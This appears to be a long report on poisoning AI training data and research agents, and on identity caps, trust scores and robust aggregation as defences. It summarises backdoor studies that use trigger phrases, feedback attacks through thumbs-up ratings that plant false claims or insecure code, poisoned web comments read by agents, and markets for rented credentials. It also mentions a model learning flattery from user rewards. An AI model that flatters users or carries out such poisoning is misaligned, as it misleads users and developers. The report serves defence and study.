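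They assume that each new record is poisoned with a fixed probability ε (unrelated to the ε of differential privacy). The attacker knows everything about the model and can choose any poisoned record within set bounds. For the simple classifier in their experiments, each record z is a vector of length at most 1, multiplied by its label of +1 or −1. The model θ changes by

θ_new = (1 − ση)θ + ηz

if it got the record wrong or only narrowly right, and otherwise just shrinks by the factor 1 − ση. The learning rate η limits how far one record can push the model. The regularisation strength σ keeps pulling the model back towards zero, so old poison gradually fades.

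To find the certificate, the researchers choose a function λ that gives every possible model a number. They then look for the worst case, over all models and all permitted poison, of

harm at the current model + expected change in λ after the next record

Over a long period, the rises and falls in λ cancel out, so the average harm can't exceed this worst case, c, whatever strategy the attacker uses. Any λ gives a valid limit, and the researchers search for one that makes c small. They can then compare values of η and σ before deployment and choose a pair that balances accuracy against the worst case.

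Bose and colleagues tried this on HelpSteer, a public dataset of chatbot answers that people scored for helpfulness, correctness and other qualities. They used an existing language model to turn each prompt and answer into a vector, then trained a linear reward model on those vectors. Badly chosen settings left the reward model open to attack, and it was more resistant under settings with lower certificates. In tests on images, with between 1% and 5% of records poisoned, the attacks they tried always did less harm than the certified limit.

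Training a commercial reward model adjusts billions of parameters, but Bose and colleagues leave deep networks to future work. The certificate also takes ε as given, which they suggest thinking of as the small share of adversarial people in a large population. If ten of 1,000 users are malicious and everyone contributes equally, ε is 1%. If each of the ten opens 100 accounts, ε rises to about 50%, and a certificate calculated for 1% no longer applies. Giving each person one credential and an equal chance of being sampled would keep ε at the proportion of malicious people.

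### How Tournesol turns trust into votes

Tournesol, a video recommendation site, is one of the few deployed systems that connect identity checks to limits on influence. Its users compare pairs of YouTube videos and say which one deserves a wider audience. Hoang, Faucon and colleagues (2021) explain in *Tournesol* that the site relies on email addresses because it found no reliable proof of personhood that would work at scale. The site manually maintains a list of domains where creating many fake accounts seems difficult, such as those of the World Health Organization and the Swiss university EPFL. The list excludes Gmail and personal domains, since the owner of a personal domain, or someone who hacked it, could create any number of addresses. The researchers concede that fake accounts can still get in and that the rule shuts out most potential contributors.

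The site therefore also lets users vouch for each other. *Solidago* (Hoang, Beylerian and colleagues, 2024) describes the software that Tournesol has used since September 2023 to turn this evidence into scores.

1. A user with a trusted email address gets a trust score of 1. Other users start at 0 and gain trust from people who vouch for them.
2. For each video, the software converts trust into voting rights and gives small ones to untrusted users.
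3. It turns each user's comparisons into that user's own scores for the videos. Someone who makes thousands of comparisons still has only one score per video.
4. It puts everyone's scores on a common scale, using as a reference the 100 most active users with a trust score of at least 0.1.
5. It combines the scores for each video with a method that limits the effect of each voting right.
6. It converts the result to a number between −100 and 100.

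If Maria has a trusted address and vouches for n people, each receives 0.8/(5 + n) of trust from her. One friend gets 0.13, while five friends get 0.08 each, so she can vouch for a few people without taking much from those she has already helped. If she vouches for 1,000 fake accounts, they get less than 0.001 each and about 0.8 in total. The fakes can gain more by vouching for one another, but Hoang and colleagues prove that their total can't exceed four times Maria's own trust, however many accounts there are.

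Tournesol's users wanted people without trusted addresses to have some say. For each video, the software adds up the trust of everyone who compared it, with private comparisons counting half. Untrusted users may then share extra voting rights of

2 + 0.1 × total trust

The table works this out for a video that 1,000 untrusted fake accounts have compared, with no honest untrusted users among the raters.

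| Fully trusted raters | Voting rights the fakes share | Fakes' share of all voting rights |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | 2 | 100% |
| 5 | 2.5 | 33% |
| 30 | 5 | 14% |
| 300 | 32 | 10% |

Popular videos are well protected. On a video that few trusted people have rated, fakes can supply most of the votes, and only the aggregation step limits the damage. A plain median would be a poor choice there. If 50 people score a video −1 and 51 score it +1, the median is +1, but two more votes for −1 would flip it. *Robust Sparse Voting* (2022), on which Solidago builds, proves that neither the mean nor the median limits a voter's influence strictly enough. Leaving aside adjustments for uncertainty, its alternative chooses the score m that minimises

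m²/(2L) + Σ wᵤ |m − xᵤ|

where xᵤ is user u's score and wᵤ that user's voting right. Each voter pulls m towards xᵤ with a force of wᵤ, however extreme xᵤ is, and the first term acts like a spring that pulls m back to zero. One full voting right can move the result by at most L, which Tournesol sets at 0.1. On a video that only fakes have rated, their two voting rights can therefore raise the score from 0 to no more than 0.2, which the site displays as about 20 out of 100.

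Solidago uses a variant that aims for a low quantile instead of the median, so a video needs broad support to score well. This should make it harder for a minority to raise a video's score, but easier to lower it.

Fake accounts can also reduce the influence of honest people who lack a trusted address. Suppose 30 trusted and 10 untrusted honest people have compared a video. The ten untrusted people share five voting rights, so each gets half a vote. If 1,000 fake accounts join them, each of the 1,010 untrusted users gets about 0.005 of a vote, and the ten honest people lose 99% of their influence. They could regain some of it if trusted users vouched for them.

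By September 2024, more than 10,000 active users had made over 190,000 comparisons of 35,000 videos, but Hoang and colleagues tested resistance to attack only in simulations. These assumed that everyone with a trusted address was honest. A small L gave better results than a larger one when many users were malicious, but was less accurate when most were trustworthy. A site has to choose L without knowing how many of its users are malicious.

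### Catching fakes by their behaviour

Some defences do without identity checks and look for accounts that behave alike. The best known is FoolsGold, which Fung, Yoon and Beschastnikh designed for federated learning and described in *Mitigating Sybils in Federated Learning Poisoning* (2018). They first tested an attack with no defence in place. Ten honest clients, each holding examples of just one digit, trained a model to read handwritten digits. One fake client that labelled 1s as 7s made the model misread 36% of 1s as 7s. Two fake clients raised this to 96%, because they outnumbered the only honest client with any 1s.

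FoolsGold assumes that fake clients with a common goal will send more similar updates than honest clients do. It adds up each client's updates over time and measures the angle between every pair of totals. A client's initial weight is

1 − (highest similarity to any other client)

so two clients with a similarity of 0.95 start with a weight of 0.05, and a further step reduces weights that low to zero. Another adjustment spares honest clients that happen to resemble a fake one.

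FoolsGold detects fake clients more easily when there are more of them. In the most extreme test, it stopped an attack with 990 fake clients and ten honest ones. Multi-Krum, a version of Krum that averages several updates, failed once more than a third of clients were fake. FoolsGold did worst against a single attacker, because there were no other attackers with similar updates, so Fung and colleagues recommend combining it with a rule such as Multi-Krum.

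An attacker who knows about FoolsGold can disguise the fakes by having one add random noise to its update while another subtracts the same noise. The two updates then look different, but their sum is unchanged. Fung and colleagues countered this by comparing only the parameters that matter most to the model's output. A more patient attacker can have the fakes check how similar their updates are and send poisoned ones only when the similarity is low. In the strictest version they tested, this took at least ten fakes for every honest client opposing them. That number would be a serious obstacle if each fake needed its own phone rather than just a script.

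FoolsGold also needs access to each client's update, so a company can't use it with a system like Prio, which hides individual contributions. Comparing every pair of clients takes far more computation as their number grows, from about 500,000 pairs for a thousand clients to about 500 billion for a million. Werthenbach and Pouwelse reproduced FoolsGold's good results in a small federated system but found that it gave poor protection in networks without a central server, where each participant has access only to its neighbours' models.

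Fake clients don't need any data to do harm. *MPAF* (2022) introduced an attack in which every fake client pushes the shared model towards a random, useless model picked by the attacker. On a dataset of shopping records, fakes equal to 10% of the clients cut accuracy by 32% even though the server used a trimmed mean. *Fake or Compromised?* (2024) notes that free phone emulators make such attacks much cheaper than taking over real users' devices. Checking clients before they join would remove that saving. According to *XFED* (2026), attacks through real clients have typically needed control of around 20% of them, which would be extremely hard on a service with millions of phones.

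### Identity checks and robust averaging compared

Tertulino, Almeida and Alencar (2026) tested these defences side by side in *Trustworthy Blockchain-based Federated Learning for Electronic Health Records*. They simulated ten hospitals training a shared model to predict which patients would die in hospital, using records of 546,028 admissions. From the tenth round of training, they added two to fifteen fake hospitals, making up 17% to 60% of participants. Some fakes sent random vectors, some added noise to avoid looking alike, and others trained on real records with the outcomes reversed.

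The median, the trimmed mean and Krum worked when fakes were a minority, but they had the advantage of being set up with the number of fakes. They failed when half the participants were fakes training on reversed outcomes. Limiting the size of updates helped only against fakes that sent random vectors. FoolsGold stopped fakes that resembled each other but not those that added noise.

The alternative was a gate that accepted updates only from hospitals with a credential from a trusted authority. It rejected every fake, and the model performed as well as it did without an attack, even when 60% of participants were fake. This result depends on the experiment's assumption that the authority was honest and never certified a fake hospital. Hospitals, which governments already license, are also easier to enrol than the unlicensed people who rate chatbot answers.

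The gate gave no protection when one or two of the largest real hospitals reversed the outcomes in their own data, because their credentials were valid. Tertulino and colleagues therefore recommend taking the median of the updates that pass the gate. This combination withstood both the fake hospitals and the dishonest real ones. Their model had only 4,225 parameters, so the experiment doesn't show whether the median would protect a large one.

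## Poisoning by real, verified people

The dishonest hospitals in that experiment were among the largest participants, so their data carried a lot of weight. A chatbot user is one of perhaps millions. A single verified user probably couldn't make the model much worse at everything, but could still teach it one particular thing.

### One user with a thumbs-up button

*LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025) studies an attacker with the same access as any other user. The attacker can write prompts and rate the answers but can't write the answers, so a false claim reaches the training data only if the model produces it first. The attacker therefore words the prompts so that the model gives the false answer about half the time, and gives that answer a thumbs-up whenever it appears. Half is close to ideal because the attacker can't reward an answer that never appears, and rewarding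 one that always appears changes the model little.

The team mainly used a training method called KTO, which works with separate thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. For each rated answer, the training program tries to reduce

loss = 1 − σ(f × β × (r − z))

where f is 1 for a thumbs-up and −1 for a thumbs-down, and r measures how much likelier the answer has become since training began. The baseline z reflects how far the model has changed overall, β sets the strength of the effect, and σ turns any number into one between 0 and 1. The program reduces the loss by making liked answers likelier and disliked answers rarer. Whether an answer is true doesn't enter into the calculation.

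Hillel and colleagues trained open models with 7 billion parameters on 2,000 simulated ratings, including 200 poisoned ones that supported false claims, such as the existence of a made-up animal. In multiple-choice tests, the model chose the false claim 5% of the time before the attack and 51% afterwards. The figure reached 65% when the attacker's prompts also contained the question the attacker wanted the model to get wrong. Scores on a general knowledge test barely changed, so a routine quality check probably wouldn't have revealed the attack.

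Another version of the attack taught the model to write code that skips a basic security check when connecting to a website. The model then wrote such code in 60% of open-ended programming tasks.

The attack was much less effective at spreading false facts outside multiple-choice tests. When the researchers asked the model an open-ended question, it gave the same answer as before training, even when 40% of the ratings were poisoned. They had to poison 5,000 of 10,000 ratings before the false claim appeared in 16% of open-ended answers. They suggest that it is easier to strengthen a habit the model already has, such as careless coding, than to teach it a fact that contradicts what it has already learned.

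The training method also mattered. With DPO, which learns from pairs of better and worse answers, the model chose the false claim in 11% of multiple-choice tests and gave it in 5% of free answers. Hillel and colleagues call these effects comparable to those under KTO, but 11% is far below KTO's 51%. They didn't test any commercial system, and they note that companies may have safeguards that outsiders can't evaluate. The attacker's prompts also don't look like ordinary questions, so a filter might catch many of them.

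### Why more honest data may not help

One attacker can sway a model even when honest users supply most of the ratings. Hillel and colleagues tested this with a false news story about the stock market. When they mixed 100 poisoned ratings with 10,000 ordinary ones, the model chose the false story 73% of the time, compared with 34% without the poisoned ratings. They attribute this to the poisoned ratings all pushing the model the same way, while the honest ratings concern other subjects and so do little to push it back.

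In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) found the same pattern in pretraining, the first and largest stage of training a language model. They trained 72 models with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters. They inserted 100, 250 or 500 documents into the training text, each containing a trigger phrase followed by gibberish. The attack failed with 100 documents, but with 250, models of every size learned to produce gibberish after the trigger and otherwise wrote normally.

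The largest models trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, but the attack needed no more poisoned documents to work on them. For a 13-billion-parameter model, the 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training text. Earlier research had assumed that an attacker needed to poison a fixed percentage, such as 0.1%, which would have required about 600 times as much poisoned text for this model. In fine-tuning, where a developer adapts a finished model with a smaller dataset, increasing the clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 also made little difference to the number of poisoned examples needed.

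Producing gibberish is a simple behaviour. Anthropic, whose researchers took part in the study, says it is unclear whether the pattern holds for larger models or for more complex attacks, such as bypassing a model's safeguards. Souly and colleagues also didn't test whether the backdoors they planted in pretraining would survive the safety training that normally follows.

Honest data does help against an attacker who wants to make the model worse overall. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, measured how much worse models became at predicting ordinary text when part of their training data was corrupt. The damage roughly followed

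Δ ≈ C × εᵃ

where Δ is the relative increase in perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, ε is the poisoned share of the data, and C and a are constants for a given model and stage of training. They prove that in a simple, smooth setting a would be 2, so halving the poisoned share would cut the damage to a quarter. The values they measured weren't whole numbers, and they drifted with the model's size and the length of training. But the damage still depends on the poisoned share, so an equal limit for every verified person would leave one vandal among a million users with almost no effect.

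### How low the cap has to be

A company has to cap each person's contributions well below the number of poisoned examples a targeted attack needs. The table assumes that each person has one identity and that an attack needs 250 examples. The last column gives the number of contributors needed for a dataset of a million examples, about the size of the one Meta built from heart reactions.

| Cap per person | People needed to supply 250 poisoned examples | People needed to supply a million examples |
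|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 250 | 1,000,000 |
| 10 | 25 | 100,000 |
| 250 | 1 | 4,000 |

This attack takes 250 ratings. If each verified person may submit 250, one person can carry it out alone, so checking identities does not stop it. If the cap is 10, the attacker needs 24 accomplices, which a small marketing firm could find among its own staff. A cap of one raises the number of people needed to 250, but a company would then need a million users to collect a million ratings, and few companies have that many users willing to leave one.

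The figure of 250 comes from documents averaging about 1,700 tokens, so it may not apply to ratings. In Hillel and colleagues' experiment, 100 poisoned ratings were enough to have a clear effect on multiple-choice answers. A company would have to test its own training process to learn how many examples an attacker needs, and leave a good margin for attacks it hasn't thought of.

As with votes on a leaderboard, a cap that resets every month gives little protection if the company keeps all the ratings. Training on a random sample can help because it leaves out most of the poisoned ratings. If the company samples a tenth of its ratings, an attacker has to submit about 2,500 to get 250 into the training data. Adding more honest ratings would not remove any of the poisoned ones.

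For text, the company should limit the length of submissions as well as their number. Anthropic points out that an attacker who could get one poisoned web page into a training set could make the page longer.

Caps are hardest to apply to text from the open web. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026) estimated how often a comment on a random web page would end up in a training dataset. Only 3.4% of pages had a comment section. In simulations, 71.9% of inserted comments survived text extraction, and 5.5% of those survived the usual quality filters. Multiplying these gives about 0.13%, so an attacker would have to try roughly 192,000 pages to place 250 documents.

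At 100 comments a day, that would take one person more than five years. But the pages belong to many websites, and a limit at each site wouldn't stop someone who comments once on each. The sites would need a joint count of each person's comments, which per-service pseudonyms are designed to prevent.

Graf and colleagues also tested whether such comments would influence a model by training small models on text that included comments favouring one company over a competitor, such as Boeing over Airbus. The models' output came to favour the same company. Further training on clean conversations reduced this effect, leaving about 40% of it in the smallest model, which had 65 million parameters, and less than 15% in one with 709 million.

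### Volunteers

An attacker may not have to pay 250 people, because some people already poison data out of conviction. Nightshade, a tool that lets artists alter their pictures to disrupt the image generators that train on them, had 250,000 downloads within five days of its release. *Anti-AI in the Wild* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work showing that fewer than 100 such pictures can corrupt a generator's output for a particular prompt.

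Poison Fountain is a service that supplies text and code with deliberate mistakes for AI companies' crawlers to collect. Of the code samples researchers checked, 66.5% contained made-up facts, misused functions or broken logic. Yet 93.6% of the samples passed a public set of filters for preparing training code, almost the same as for real code (95.0%). The filters check formatting, not whether the code works.

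Some of this material has already reached public archives. Common Crawl, a collection of web pages that many developers train on, held 564 documents from three addresses that served poison or trapped crawlers in endless generated pages. The researchers didn't show that any of it had changed a commercial model. Poisoning seems to be a minority tactic. It made up 4.6% of the actions against AI that they found in Reddit communities devoted to the dispute. But people who poison data openly, each under a single identity, would pass every check for fake users.

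### Verified people who submit a chatbot's answers

Companies often pay people to write or rate examples because they want human judgement. A worker who has passed an identity check can still paste the task into a chatbot and submit its answer.

Xu and Malkin (2026), in *A Penny for Your Prompts*, looked for AI use in surveys of 250 people in mid-2025. They recorded typing, copying and switching between browser tabs, and flagged people who seemed to have used AI for at least one written answer. They flagged fewer than 10% on Prolific, a platform that recruits research participants, and more than 80% on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks. Everyone had an approval rating above 98%, so a high rating did not guarantee human answers. Xu and Malkin couldn't confirm who had used AI, or distinguish people who had used it only to correct their grammar from people who had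 used it to write the whole answer.

Asking people not to use AI was sometimes enough to stop them. One group on Prolific showed no sign of using it after being asked not to. Blocking copy and paste on Mechanical Turk made the answers worse.

People can also hand the whole task to an AI agent. 404 Media's *A Researcher Made an AI That Completely Breaks the Online Surveys* reported that Sean Westwood of Dartmouth College had built a program that completes surveys by itself, and that he called it an existential threat to online survey research. Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026) replied that such warnings are overstated and conflate separate risks. One of these researchers works for Prolific and another has advised it.

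Later measurements suggest that a platform's enrolment procedures affect how many AI agents answer its surveys. Zhang, Walatka and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms*, chose five tests that AI agents often fail and people rarely do. Among 211 people who took the survey in person, 2.4% failed at least one. The rate was 6% on Prolific and 41% among Mechanical Turk workers, with five other platforms in between. The researchers report that enrolment procedures on the platforms with low rates seem to prevent anyone from launching many agents at once. An agent built with full knowledge of the tests was never caught, but it cost $6.23 to complete a survey that paid $1.

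These tests may miss people who get a chatbot's help with their own answers, and identity checks don't address that. Prolific advertises "100% human, ID-checked participants". *Recognising and mitigating LLM Pollution in online behavioural research* reports a pilot study on the platform in which 45% of participants copied or pasted, or tried to, on a page with an open question. That doesn't prove they used AI, since people also copy text for other reasons. Natalia Pinzón, who studies the integrity of survey data, told Retraction Watch that the broader problem includes coordinated fraud by people, some of whom use language models.

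The main danger for a company training a model is that the answers are no longer independent. If 1,000 verified raters all ask the same chatbot which of two answers is better, the company gets something closer to one opinion than to 1,000. Zhang, Walatka and colleagues saw how this can distort results when they asked people how ethical it is to use AI to complete surveys. The average rating from Mechanical Turk was 2.33, but it fell to 1.22 when they excluded everyone who had failed a test.

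Device attestation wouldn't solve the problem either, because a worker can read a chatbot's answer on a laptop and type it into a genuine phone. A company could instead monitor how people type, as these researchers did, but that would record much more about them than a personhood credential would reveal.

### Honest praise for bad answers

People can also mislead a model without cheating. In *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025) studied feedback that users give in conversation, such as "Great job!" or a request to fix a mistake. They used two public chat collections, LMSYS from Chatbot Arena and WildChat from people using a free chatbot for everyday tasks.

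In both LMSYS and WildChat, the prompts that led to praise were slightly more toxic than average. The researchers read these prompts and found that users tended to praise the model for going along with improper requests. In LMSYS, the prompts behind praise were also the least clear and useful, and many were attempts to get round the model's safeguards. In WildChat, praise tended to follow good, demanding prompts, so the value of praise as a training signal depends on who uses the service and why.

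These comparisons are somewhat rough because the researchers used a language model to find the feedback, and on full conversations it correctly identified praise, complaints and neutral messages only 55% of the time. They also found that training a model to repeat praised answers and avoid criticised ones can make it worse. Using what people said in their complaints improved answers to short questions but not to longer, more complex ones.

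Limiting each person's influence does little when the problem comes from many people who each have a small influence. If most users reward flattery, as may have happened with GPT-4o, giving each person exactly one vote would only measure that preference more accurately. The company has to decide what it wants the model to learn and, where users' ratings reward something else, use other evidence such as expert reviews or a separate safety reward.

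### Posts that agents read

Some AI systems can pass on a false claim without training on it. Research agents, for example, search the web and write cited reports from the pages they find. In *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content*, Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov (2026) noticed that agents kept retrieving the same Reddit threads and other public pages, even when users worded their questions differently. An attacker can find such a page with a few searches and add a comment containing the false claim.

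They tested this on three open systems with 176 questions about subjects such as restaurants and antivirus software. They altered the search results before these reached the agent, rather than posting anything online. Each time, they added about 13 words to the listing for one page, recommending something invented, such as a restaurant. The agents retrieved that page for 57–76% of questions, depending on the system, and 22–37% of all reports mentioned the invented recommendation. In a separate test with 460 questions about medical supplements, 10% of one system's reports recommended a nonexistent compound.

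Commercial agents may be safer, but the team couldn't test the attack on them without posting false claims on the real web. Google's Gemini Deep Research took 12% of its citations from sites where users write the content. OpenAI's agent cited three such pages in 176 reports.

This attack needs only one comment from one verified person, so limiting each person to one comment wouldn't prevent it. Ignoring all user-written sites would prevent it, and in a test of one system this lowered the quality score only from 4.30 to 4.26 out of 5. The researchers warn that the score doesn't fully capture what readers lose, such as first-hand advice. Filters that look for garbled text were counterproductive because the poisoned comments were more fluent than ordinary ones.

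*FORGE (2026)* found that isolated false documents had little effect when an agent also had honest sources to compare them with. Several false documents that supported one another had more effect, because the agent treated them as independent confirmation. An agent that knew they all came from the same person could count them as one source. Giving each user one pseudonym would make that possible within a single forum, but an attacker could still spread the documents over several websites.

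### Tracing and removing the poison

Verified identities become more useful once somebody has noticed bad data, because a company can then identify who supplied it, remove everything else that person sent and refuse their future contributions.

Finding the source is easiest when an agent has just read it. *Tracing Target Answers in Poisoned Retrieval Corpora via Token Influence Attribution (2026)* describes a method that examines the few documents behind an answer. In one test, the method had a true-positive rate of 88% and a false-positive rate of 13%. That is good enough for deciding which posts a moderator should review first, but not for banning people automatically, since many honest posters would lose their accounts.

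A trained model provides no such list of documents. If the company discovers the trigger phrase or the false claim, it can search its dataset for those words, but some poisoned data doesn't look suspicious. *Phantom Transfer (2026)* describes poisoned data that survives defences based on data inspection, and finds that it can make models more favourable towards chosen public figures.

If each person has one pseudonym per dataset, all the records they send to it can be linked, so finding one poisoned record can expose the others. This helps most against a poisoner who sent many records. With a cap of 250 records per person, one discovery can expose 249 more poisoned records, while with a cap of 1 it exposes none. A low cap still protects better, because the attacker has to recruit many more people, any of whom might reveal the attack.

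A company can't tell from a pseudonym why someone sent bad data. The person may have planned an attack, trusted a chatbot's wrong answer or believed something false. The company can remove the records without knowing the reason, but a permanent ban would be harder to justify without evidence of intent. The company would also need the person's name to take them to court, and a personhood credential is designed to hide that name.

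Deleting poisoned records doesn't change a model that has already learned from them. In *Thought-Transfer (2026)*, an attack succeeded 81% of the time before further training on clean data and 80% after. In Souly and colleagues' experiments, clean training weakened a backdoor, but slowly. The reliable remedy is to return to a version of the model from before the poisoning and train it again without the poisoned records.

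That is manageable for feedback, because the company can usually go back to the model from before the feedback and repeat only the last stage. Repeating the pretraining of a large model costs far more. The company may not have to find every bad record, though. In Souly and colleagues' experiments, 250 poisoned documents created a backdoor but 100 didn't, so removing 200 of 250 could be enough to prevent that kind of backdoor. A research agent needs no retraining, and the false claim disappears once the website removes the post and search engines update their copies.

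Excluding poisoners requires pseudonyms that people can't replace. It works against someone who has to keep contributing, such as a company that wants a chatbot to keep recommending its products through several updates, but not against an attacker who needed only one training run and has already succeeded.

Detection can also come very late. On Chinese Wikipedia, a single editor wrote hundreds of false articles about Russian history, and nobody noticed for more than a decade. A company could hold back each new contributor's ratings for a few months to allow time to catch a poisoner before training on them. The delay would also slow learning from honest newcomers, and it would help only if somebody used the time to check for poisoning.

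## Rented, stolen and wrongly issued credentials

An attacker who needs 250 people only has to get them to hand over the use of their credentials, not persuade them to poison a model. Each person enrolled once and each credential is genuine, so the company counts 250 separate contributors even though the attacker decides what they all submit.

Anonymity makes renting out credentials easy and hard to trace. If Maria has 100 single-use tokens, she can send them to a buyer as a file. The company that receives them from the buyer can't link them to her, and the issuer knows only that she collected her monthly supply. Porcelli calls someone who does this a renter, and accepts that his system can't distinguish rented tokens from those a person has given to her own software. If the company uses pseudonyms, Maria has to give the buyer her private key or have her phone sign whatever the buyer sends.

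### Idena's hired participants

The best-documented case of renting is Idena, a cryptocurrency network that aimed to give each person one account, one vote and an equal reward. *Compressed to 0* (Ohlhaver, Nikulin and Berman, 2024) traces its history from its launch in August 2019 to May 2022. Nikulin co-founded Idena, and he and Berman hold its tokens, so they probably had little to gain from exaggerating its problems.

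Idena used picture puzzles instead of passports or iris scans. Every one to three weeks, all participants had to log in at the same moment and solve six puzzles within two minutes. Each puzzle was a set of photos that told a story in one order and made no sense in another. Bots couldn't pass at the time, and hardly anyone could take the test for more than one account at once. Douceur had concluded that, without a central authority, tests work only if they are simultaneous and participants have similar resources. Idena came close to meeting these conditions by testing people instead of their computers.

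Idena also made accounts hard to sell. It locked away 20% of each account's earnings. Anyone with the private key could withdraw this money, but doing so closed the account. A buyer therefore had to worry that the seller, who still knew the key, would take the money and close the account. The buyer would also have to pass the test every few weeks.

Operators hired people instead. An account typically earned between $2 and $14 a round, for perhaps half an hour's work. Ohlhaver and colleagues put the median wage at about $0.72 an hour in Indonesia and $2.18 in Russia, two countries where operators were active. An operator could pay people local rates to take the test, then control their accounts and keep the rest of the earnings. Some participants used a modified app that hid the private key from them, so they may not have known they had an account. One Indonesian operator had over 1,400 paid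 accounts, about two-thirds of the 2,060 needed for the illustrative attack on Arena.

Ohlhaver and colleagues examined all 31 groups that had ever contained more than 100 accounts. In every group they found signs that an outsider held the keys, such as many accounts making transactions at the same moment or sending their earnings to one address. Payments between groups showed that some shared an operator, leaving 23 separate operators who controlled at least about 40% of Idena's accounts by May 2022. Operators with about 14% of all accounts admitted paying participants. For the rest, the researchers inferred payment from the transactions and from the absence of the advertising or complaints they would expect with a legitimate service. A few groups may therefore have been voluntary.

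Idena tried to alert participants by adding watermarks to the puzzles, with little effect. A change to the voting rules worked better. From March 2021, accounts could openly join a pool and share one computer to run the network, which was cheaper than using one each, but the whole pool had a single vote. By May 2022, pools with more than 15 accounts held 61% of the accounts but only 2.4% of the votes.

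A company could likewise count all accounts run by the same operator as one contributor, but it would have to know which accounts those were. Pool operators on Idena revealed their pools because they cared more about money than votes. A poisoner wants influence and would not give it up for any discount on running costs.

### Accounts and irises for sale

Idena's operators had to find their own participants, but websites now make recruitment easier. Mehta and Deshkumar (2026), in *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans*, studied RentAHuman, a marketplace launched in February 2026 where AI agents can hire people. They collected the 303 job listings publicly visible on 20 February. A little over half were still open, and about a third had come through channels meant for software, though people may have been responsible for some of those.

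Across all types of task, the median offer paid $25 per worker. Eight offers sought accounts, for a median of $13 each. One poster wanted up to 100 people to open Gmail accounts and register them with Google Voice, a phone service, for $12 to $15. Other offers paid $3 to $5 in cryptocurrency to people who signed up with an exchange and passed its identity check.

These are offers, not completed sales. Posters had filled fewer than 1% of the places. One of the researchers followed an Instagram page as an offer required and sent proof, but nobody accepted the application or paid. Plenty of workers were willing, though, since one of the Gmail offers drew 87 applications. Mehta and Deshkumar found that seven simple screening rules would have flagged 52 offers with one false alarm, but a careful poster could reword an offer to avoid them.

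People have also offered credentials from World, formerly Worldcoin, for sale. Biometric Update's *Worldcoin may have a biometric data black market problem* cites a Chinese report that sellers were offering iris scans from Cambodia for less than $30. The report didn't establish whether the scans were genuine or had ever worked. According to CryptoSlate's *Worldcoin faces privacy concerns as iris scan black market emerges*, World replied that the main problem was people selling World IDs that had already passed verification. Traders Union's *ZachXBT compares Worldcoin model to FTX tactics* reports that the blockchain investigator ZachXBT shared a screenshot of verified accounts on sale for as little as $0.50.

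### Rented jobs in AI training

Some of the people who write and rate examples for AI companies work through rented accounts. Scale AI, a large supplier of training data, runs a platform called Outlier that pays workers according to wages in their country. To open an account, a worker must provide identity documents, tax details and a local phone number. An American or European account is therefore valuable to someone in a country where Outlier pays less.

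AlgorithmWatch's *Scams and Shadow Workers* describes Facebook and WhatsApp groups where people sell such accounts or lend them to a "tasker" for a share of the pay. When a reporter posed as an owner offering taskers 40% of the earnings, six people in Kenya discussed the job with him. One said a Canadian owner already gave him 50%. Another complained that Outlier had blocked 40 of his accounts. Taskers said they hid their location by connecting through home internet addresses in the account's country.

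The problem seems to be widespread. Briefly's *AI training is booming* quotes a Business Insider investigation that found at least 100 Facebook groups selling access to AI training accounts, some of them fake. Internal documents showed that Scale AI had struggled with fraudulent and duplicate accounts for years and had barred users in some countries from certain projects. Outlier told AlgorithmWatch that it requires every contributor to pass identity verification and looks for suspicious behaviour.

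Most of these taskers probably want better pay and have no interest in poisoning a model. If a Kenyan mathematician works through one Italian account, the client still gets one person's judgement but is wrong about who and where that person is. Someone who coordinates 40 accounts is more dangerous, because he could tell all his taskers to favour the same answers.

Poor control over contributors can let bad data through. According to Futurism, contributors flooded a Scale AI programme for training Google's systems with gibberish, false information and chatbot-generated text between March 2023 and April 2024, and many still got paid. The article doesn't link this spam to rented accounts.

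The table compares some of these prices, assuming an attacker needs 2,060 identities. The first row is the cost of paying people to pass a test like Idena's. The others are advertised prices.

| What the attacker pays for | Price each | Price for 2,060 |
|---|---:|---:|
| Half an hour's work at Indonesia's median wage | $0.36 | $742 |
| Verified World account, lowest price | $0.50 | $1,030 |
| Sign-up with an identity check at a cryptocurrency exchange | $3–5 | $6,180–10,300 |
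| New Gmail and Google Voice accounts | $12–15 | $24,720–30,900 |
| Iris scan for World | under $30 | under $61,800 |
| Outlier account | $70 | $144,200 |

An attacker might pay much more than this, because many sellers are dishonest. AlgorithmWatch's reporters agreed to buy an Outlier account for $70, paid another $30 when the seller demanded it, and still received nothing. Even so, a verified identity may cost only a few dollars, which is much more than the ten cents for a phone verification. A company that would profit from first place on a leaderboard could afford that, though it may find recruiting 2,060 willing people harder than paying them.

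### Stolen credentials

A thief can get the same identities without their owners' consent. Porcelli points out that a token-stealing program can use no more than the victim's quota, so an attacker who wants to spread 200 poisoned records over 200 people needs 200 victims. Malware could infect that many phones. A phone's security chip can keep malware from copying the key, but malware that controls the phone may still be able to get signatures from the chip. Single-use tokens are easier to steal if the browser stores them as ordinary data.

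If a company checks a credential only at sign-up and relies on a password afterwards, anyone who steals the password gets the account's verified status without needing the key. A $60 offer on RentAHuman for help with one-time passwords, the codes that many services send to confirm a login, attracted 79 applications. A company can avoid this weakness by requiring a new proof with every rating.

Biometric credentials create another risk, because people can't change their irises. Ohlhaver and colleagues describe how an attacker with someone's iris data might fool an orb into issuing a new World ID, which would cancel the victim's old one. The attacker would have to get past the orb's sensors, but World expects determined attackers to manage this sometimes, according to its white paper.

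Unlike a seller, a victim has a reason to report the theft. If Maria notices that her key is missing, she can tell the company which pseudonym is hers, and it can delete everything submitted under that name since the theft. If the thief took tokens, her phone may still have their serial numbers, which would let the company find the ratings submitted with them. But she has to notice the theft first, and an anonymous system doesn't send her a record of where her tokens were used.

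### Issuers that certify fake people

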